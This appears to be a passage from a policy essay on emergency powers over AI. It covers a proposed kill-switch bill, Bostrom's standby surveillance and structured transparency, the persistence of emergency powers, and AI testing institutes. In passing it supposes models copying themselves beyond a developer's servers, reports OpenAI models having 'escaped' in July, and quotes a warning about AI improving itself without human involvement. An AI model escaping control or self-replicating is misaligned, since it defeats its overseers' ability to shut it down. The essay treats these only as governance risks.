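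A voluntary Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI matches its responses to the level of danger. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" can face limits on further development or release. A legislature could use the same approach for emergency orders.

### Who may shut down what, and when

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on the legal site Lawfare, that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified.

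The Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who decides, but whether that is the right person is a harder question. Stan (2026) points out in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the Trump administration would hold the power, and a president might use it for purposes unrelated to safety. Requiring a second official to agree would provide a check but could slow the response.

A stronger objection is that it is unclear what a shutdown would switch off. An order could apply to one version of a model, every version, or every product built on it. It would also bind only the company that received it. If somebody had stolen the weights, or the model had copied itself elsewhere, turning off the developer's servers would leave those copies running.

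TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that shutting down a model would also cut off businesses that depend on it. The bill would have CISA consider milder measures when it writes its rules, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. These could greatly reduce the harm from a false alarm.

Suppose officials receive 100 reports a year, two of which describe real emergencies. They recognize both, but also mistake 5 per cent of the other 98, or about five, for emergencies. If they order a shutdown each time, five of the seven shutdowns are mistakes. Ignoring the harm done by the two justified shutdowns, the policy is worthwhile only if each of them prevents at least two and a half times as much harm as a mistaken one causes. If officials instead order a brief slowdown that does a tenth as much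 harm as a shutdown and prevents half the harm of a real emergency, the policy is worthwhile as long as a real emergency would do at least half as much harm as a mistaken shutdown.

The export controls on Anthropic's models in June show why precise controls matter. The government restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time and had to cut everybody off, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government interrupted the models' use without the Kill Switch Act, but the power it used was poorly suited to the task. Supporters of the Act can reasonably cite this episode, because the Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts and would give them a quick way to ask for reconsideration.

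Lieu argues that the government needs "the clear authority and process" to stop a rogue model. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, says that no current law guarantees that companies could shut down their most powerful models. This gap is the best argument for the bill, because companies can build and test a shutdown mechanism before anyone settles exactly when the government should use it. The disagreement over triggers is a good reason to revise the emergency power, but not a strong one for delaying the requirement that companies be able to shut their models down.

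An untested shutdown mechanism may fail when needed, or disable systems that nobody knew depended on the model. Bureau of AI recommends recording who can disable each important system, how long it takes and what else would stop working, then rehearsing the procedure on paper and, where feasible, in a live drill. OpenAI's system for halting training jobs suggests that a fast shutdown is possible, but a model with millions of users would be harder to stop safely.

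Newsom's order proposed that independent organizations continually verify kill switches. The federal bill requires CISA to verify a shutdown only after ordering one, though the agency could use its yearly rules to require drills before any such order.

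## Capacity kept on standby and the risk of abuse

An emergency power is useful only if officials already have the means to carry it out. Bostrom suggests that a state could build in advance a system for watching everyone and intercepting suspects, then leave most of it unused until a dangerous technology appeared. If officials then had only hours of warning, they would just have to turn the system up. The world would already have left one part of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, because that part depends on what states are able to prevent.

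Bostrom admits that even an idle surveillance system would do some harm. He quotes Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who wrote in 2013 about the US National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records. Sanchez imagines compulsory cameras in every home, which the police may switch on only with a warrant. Even if the police obeyed the law for years, the cameras would still be there when a panicked or malicious government came to power. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to switch the system on.

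### Building in calm or in a crisis

Bostrom's first reply is that a careful project begun in a calm period might make tyranny less likely, if it kept frightened people from starting a riskier one during a crisis.

Suppose a system designed in calm conditions has a 5 per cent chance of leading to tyranny, and one rushed through after an attack has a 20 per cent chance. Building early then lowers the overall risk of tyranny only if the chance of such a rush is above 25 per cent, because 25 per cent of 20 is 5. Someone who thinks black balls are unlikely will put that chance much lower, and so should expect the early system to make tyranny more likely.

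The calculation also assumes that the safeguards survive the crisis. A frightened government could suspend the rules and keep the cameras. If it had no cameras, it would need years to install them, and public fear might fade before it finished. Keeping a surveillance system on standby removes this delay, which protects against abuse.

Bostrom adds that some extra risk of tyranny might be worth accepting in return for protection against Type-1 dangers, which come from individuals and small groups. His argument is consistent, but it depends on how likely those dangers are.

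### Structured transparency

His second reply is to design the system to be hard to misuse. Under "structured transparency", several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and each decision-maker sees only the information needed for the decision. For example, a court, an opposition party and an inspectorate might each hold part of a cryptographic key. An official looking for someone making a pathogen would see the suspicious purchases but nothing else about the buyer.

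Bostrom also describes a kind of jury, in which software would send an anonymized video clip to 100 random citizens. The authorities would see the identifiable version only if at least 10 of those citizens thought it needed investigation. He thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to a system that is effective and hard to subvert, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

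The number of parties that must agree makes a large difference. Suppose there are five, and each has a 95 per cent chance of approving action in a real emergency and a 10 per cent chance of approving an abuse. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Rule | Real emergency approved | Abuse approved |
|---|---|---|
| One party decides | 95% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 77% | 0.001% |

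The three-of-five rule is better than a single decision-maker in both respects. But if there is a 2 per cent chance that one political faction gains control of all five parties, the risk of abuse is at least 2 per cent under any of these rules, and cryptography can't reduce it.

Independent parties can also approve too much. From 2006 the NSA needed a special court's permission to keep collecting phone records in bulk, and had to renew it about every three months. The judges met in secret, normally heard only the government's side, and kept renewing the permission for years. A structured system would need someone whose job is to argue against switching it on.

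Bostrom concedes that a well-intentioned project might have design flaws that appear only after it has run normally for a while. Even if it worked perfectly, other governments might copy its surveillance without its safeguards.

### The incentives of a surveillance state

Some critics of the paper doubt that safeguards would be enough, because a state with these powers would have bad incentives. It would need to stay in power to do its job, so it could come to treat dissent as a danger to civilization. It might also hold back harmless new industries because they create rival centres of wealth, while keeping the most dangerous weapons and AI systems for itself. And a government that can prevent a disaster may not do so. Many countries keep farm subsidies that economists have criticized for generations, because a small, well-organized group benefits from them.

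The critics add that surveillance may be unnecessary, because cheap vaccines or better masks could defeat an engineered pathogen. Defenders of the paper answer that a Type-1 black ball is by definition one that such measures fail to stop. They also suggest that unusually strong controls might be needed only during a dangerous period.

The point about definitions is correct, but it weakens the practical case. When a dangerous pathogen first appears, nobody will know whether vaccines can deal with it, and therefore whether it is the kind of danger that justifies the system. The hope that strong controls would be temporary depends on a government giving them up.

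Nielsen is more hopeful about the design problem, though he shares the critics' distaste for the panopticon. He asks whether anyone could build "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it protects people's freedom and still detects catastrophic threats. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done to individuals, given that Apple alone knows more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. Existing surveillance systems usually have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among organizations with different motives, so he thinks some improvements are obvious.

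This is a good reason to do the research. The record of American companies and agencies is weaker evidence, because they have operated under governments constrained by courts and elections. Sanchez worries about what happens when those constraints no longer hold.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that American government grew like a ratchet during the twentieth century. It took on new powers in each great crisis, including the two world wars and the Depression, and afterwards gave up only some of them. Officials and businesses that benefited from the powers defended them, courts had accepted them, and the public had got used to them.

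One of his examples closely resembles a standby power. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce during the war with Germany. In March 1933, in peacetime, President Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country. He may have been right to close them, but the law's drafters had not written it for that purpose.

An expiry date is a weak check on emergency powers when the person who holds them can extend them alone. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four declared national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that about 470 legal provisions gave the government special powers during an emergency. Congress responded in 1976 with a law under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades.

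Critics of the ratchet argument point out that US federal spending fell almost to its pre-war level after the Second World War. It was just under 10 per cent of GDP in 1940, over 40 per cent at the height of the war and about 11 per cent in 1948. Government can also grow without a crisis. Sweden stayed neutral in both world wars, yet its public spending rose from about 31 to 60 per cent of GDP between 1960 and 1980. Rising incomes and demand for welfare explain that growth better than emergencies do.

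Higgs can answer that budgets don't measure legal powers or changed attitudes. He is right, and the Trading with the Enemy Act is a good example, but this answer makes his theory hard to test. Some emergency powers do end. The British Parliament put a two-year limit on most of the temporary powers in its Coronavirus Act of 2020, and they lapsed on schedule or earlier.

The NSA's phone-records programme lasted much longer. It began after the attacks of September 2001, and Congress ended the bulk collection only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. In 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

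Lockdowns inconvenienced everybody every day, so voters wanted them to stop, but hardly anyone noticed the collection of phone records. Standby surveillance would be more like the phone records, which is a reason to expect a government to keep it even if it turned out to be useless.

### Testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Milder forms of standing capacity don't require watching the whole population. The best-developed example for AI is the UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in November 2023. It has £66 million a year (about $89 million) and more than 100 technical staff. According to DSIT, its parent department, the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers.

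Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 budget package included an additional £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a national laboratory on AI and biosecurity.

A study by the AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at cyberattacks as the best closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. So when testers find a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model, the government may have about half a year before people can download something similar. It can use that time to repair its networks if it already has testers, but will probably lose most of it if it still has to recruit them.

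The institute also has access to decision-makers. In late November it warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's letter as saying that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, announced a cabinet committee on AI and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. None of this restrains developers, but the government did hear the warning from its own experts.

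The American counterpart is much weaker. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, although most leading developers are American. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of the centre's parent agency has run it since.

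The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politicians will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

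Congress may make the centre more secure by establishing it in law. In June, a House committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would do this and provide $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

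Chatham House recommends giving such institutes a formal role in crises and placing their staff close to political power, but the American case shows the risk in that. The British institute is also part of a government department, and a different prime minister could have kept its letter private. A legal right to publish its main findings, except details that would help attackers, would protect an institute better than goodwill.

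### Staff, reporting channels, monitoring and exercises

An institute that tests models may not be able to handle an emergency. Chatham House therefore proposes rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries, similar to those the World Health Organization sends to disease outbreaks, who would diagnose the problem and help to contain it. Between emergencies, the teams could practise on smaller incidents, of which there are plenty. Burnham said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times.

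The teams need information, and companies hold most of it. Chatham House wants trusted emergency channels between governments and companies, including energy and telecommunications companies that an AI failure could affect. Bostrom also recommends better systems for whistleblowers. Aviation offers a good model. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and other aviation staff, and it removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA does not regulate airlines, so pilots have less reason to fear reporting to it. An AI reporting channel could protect confidentiality in the same way, except in emergencies when officials have to know which company is involved.

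Monitoring large computing clusters would show governments who can train the most advanced models. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any cluster above 10^20 operations per second, which at the time meant roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips. A register like this is cheap and reveals little about what a company is doing. Checking what the chips are computing is much harder and more intrusive. Chatham House notes that chips that can report how people use them do not yet exist at scale.

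As a stopgap, it suggests that third parties monitor AI systems through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch markets for strange behaviour. This could detect a fault in a product on sale, but it would miss models that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI models that escaped in July.

Exercises are the cheapest way to test whether these arrangements work together. In October 2016 the British government spent three days rehearsing its response to an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. Officials concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic and made 22 recommendations. According to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, they had completed only eight by June 2020. Somebody needs the money and authority to correct the weaknesses an exercise reveals.

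### Capacity that decays

California lost a much larger investment. Starting in 2006, after a bird flu scare, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration spent more than $200 million preparing for a pandemic. The state bought three 200-bed mobile hospitals, about 2,400 ventilators and 50 million protective masks. In 2011, during a budget crisis, Schwarzenegger's successor, Jerry Brown, cut the money for storing and maintaining them. The state gave away the hospitals and ventilators and let the masks expire. The *Los Angeles Times* and the news organization Reveal, which documented the case in March 2020, put the saving at no more than $5.8 million a year.

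Keeping the supplies until COVID-19 arrived would have cost about $50 million, a quarter of what the state had paid for them. But nobody in 2011 knew a pandemic was nine years away, and California had schools and hospitals to pay for. The legislators who made the cut saved money immediately, and other people dealt with the consequences.

Governance capacity for AI can disappear quickly because much of it consists of people and legal authority. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting rule for large computing clusters, 15 months after it was issued. A testing institute that loses its experts may have to start again, because the tests they leave behind can soon become too easy for newer models.

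Higgs argues that governments hold on to emergency powers, but the spare ventilators were not kept. The difference may lie in who benefits. An intelligence agency will fight to keep a surveillance programme that it uses every day. The ventilators had no such defender, because they cost money every year and gave nobody power. A government that builds both kinds of capacity may therefore keep the dangerous kind and lose the useful kind.

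A legislature could counter this by making coercive powers expire quickly unless it votes to renew them, while funding staff and equipment for five or ten years at a time. Regular work also helps. The British institute tests new models all the time, so ministers can see what they are paying for and the staff stay in practice.

### Ranking the capacities

The table lists the capacities roughly from easiest to hardest to justify. The entries are estimates, based where possible on the cases above.

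| Capacity | Lead time | Cost if the danger never comes | Harm if a government misuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis exercises | Weeks to months | Very low | Very low |
| Secure reporting channels | Months | Very low | Low: leaked secrets, exposed whistleblowers |
| Trained response teams | 1–2 years | Low, since they can handle ordinary incidents | Low |
| Testing institutes | 2–3 years | Tens of millions of pounds a year | Moderate: false reassurance, biased findings |
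| Monitoring of large clusters | Under a year for a register, several years for reliable checks | Low for a register, higher for checks | Moderate: exposed trade secrets, pressure on disfavoured companies |
| Standby surveillance of everyone | Many years | Up to 1 per cent of world GDP a year | Extreme |

A long lead time is the main reason to start building a capacity early, but the capacities that take longest also tend to be the most expensive and the most dangerous if abused. Testing institutes are a partial exception because, although they take years to build, even a badly run one has no power to arrest people. They are therefore the best candidate for building before the danger is clear. A government that has neglected exercises, by contrast, can still organize one fairly quickly.

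### What depends on the vulnerable world hypothesis

The first four capacities are worth having under most views of the future, because they help with ordinary cyberattacks and faulty products even if no black ball appears. The British institute, for instance, costs £66 million a year and pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a £10 billion loss by about two-thirds of a percentage point. Such a loss would be about a third of one per cent of Britain's annual output, far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. A register of large clusters is cheap enough to justify in the same way.

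Justifying inspections of what those clusters compute requires a stronger belief, that somebody might soon train a model whose danger outweighs the loss of commercial secrecy. A person can hold that belief about AI without accepting the vulnerable world hypothesis for technology in general. Since reliable checks would take years to develop, it makes sense to fund the research now and decide later whether to require them.

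Standby surveillance of everyone is hard to justify without the hypothesis, but accepting it is not enough. Someone who accepts it mainly because they fear a race between states would gain little from watching private citizens. The case for surveillance also requires that Type-1 dangers are likely, that they will come with very little warning, and that the safeguards will hold under a bad government. There is little evidence that the safeguards would hold.

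Bostrom mentions some narrower versions in his notes. A state could bar suspects from buying particular equipment, or make only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags. The equipment ban is milder, but a hostile government could abuse either list. Someone who takes Type-1 dangers seriously could instead begin with small-scale structured transparency in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Staff there already accept some monitoring, and researchers could pay people to try to subvert the system before anyone proposed using it on the public.
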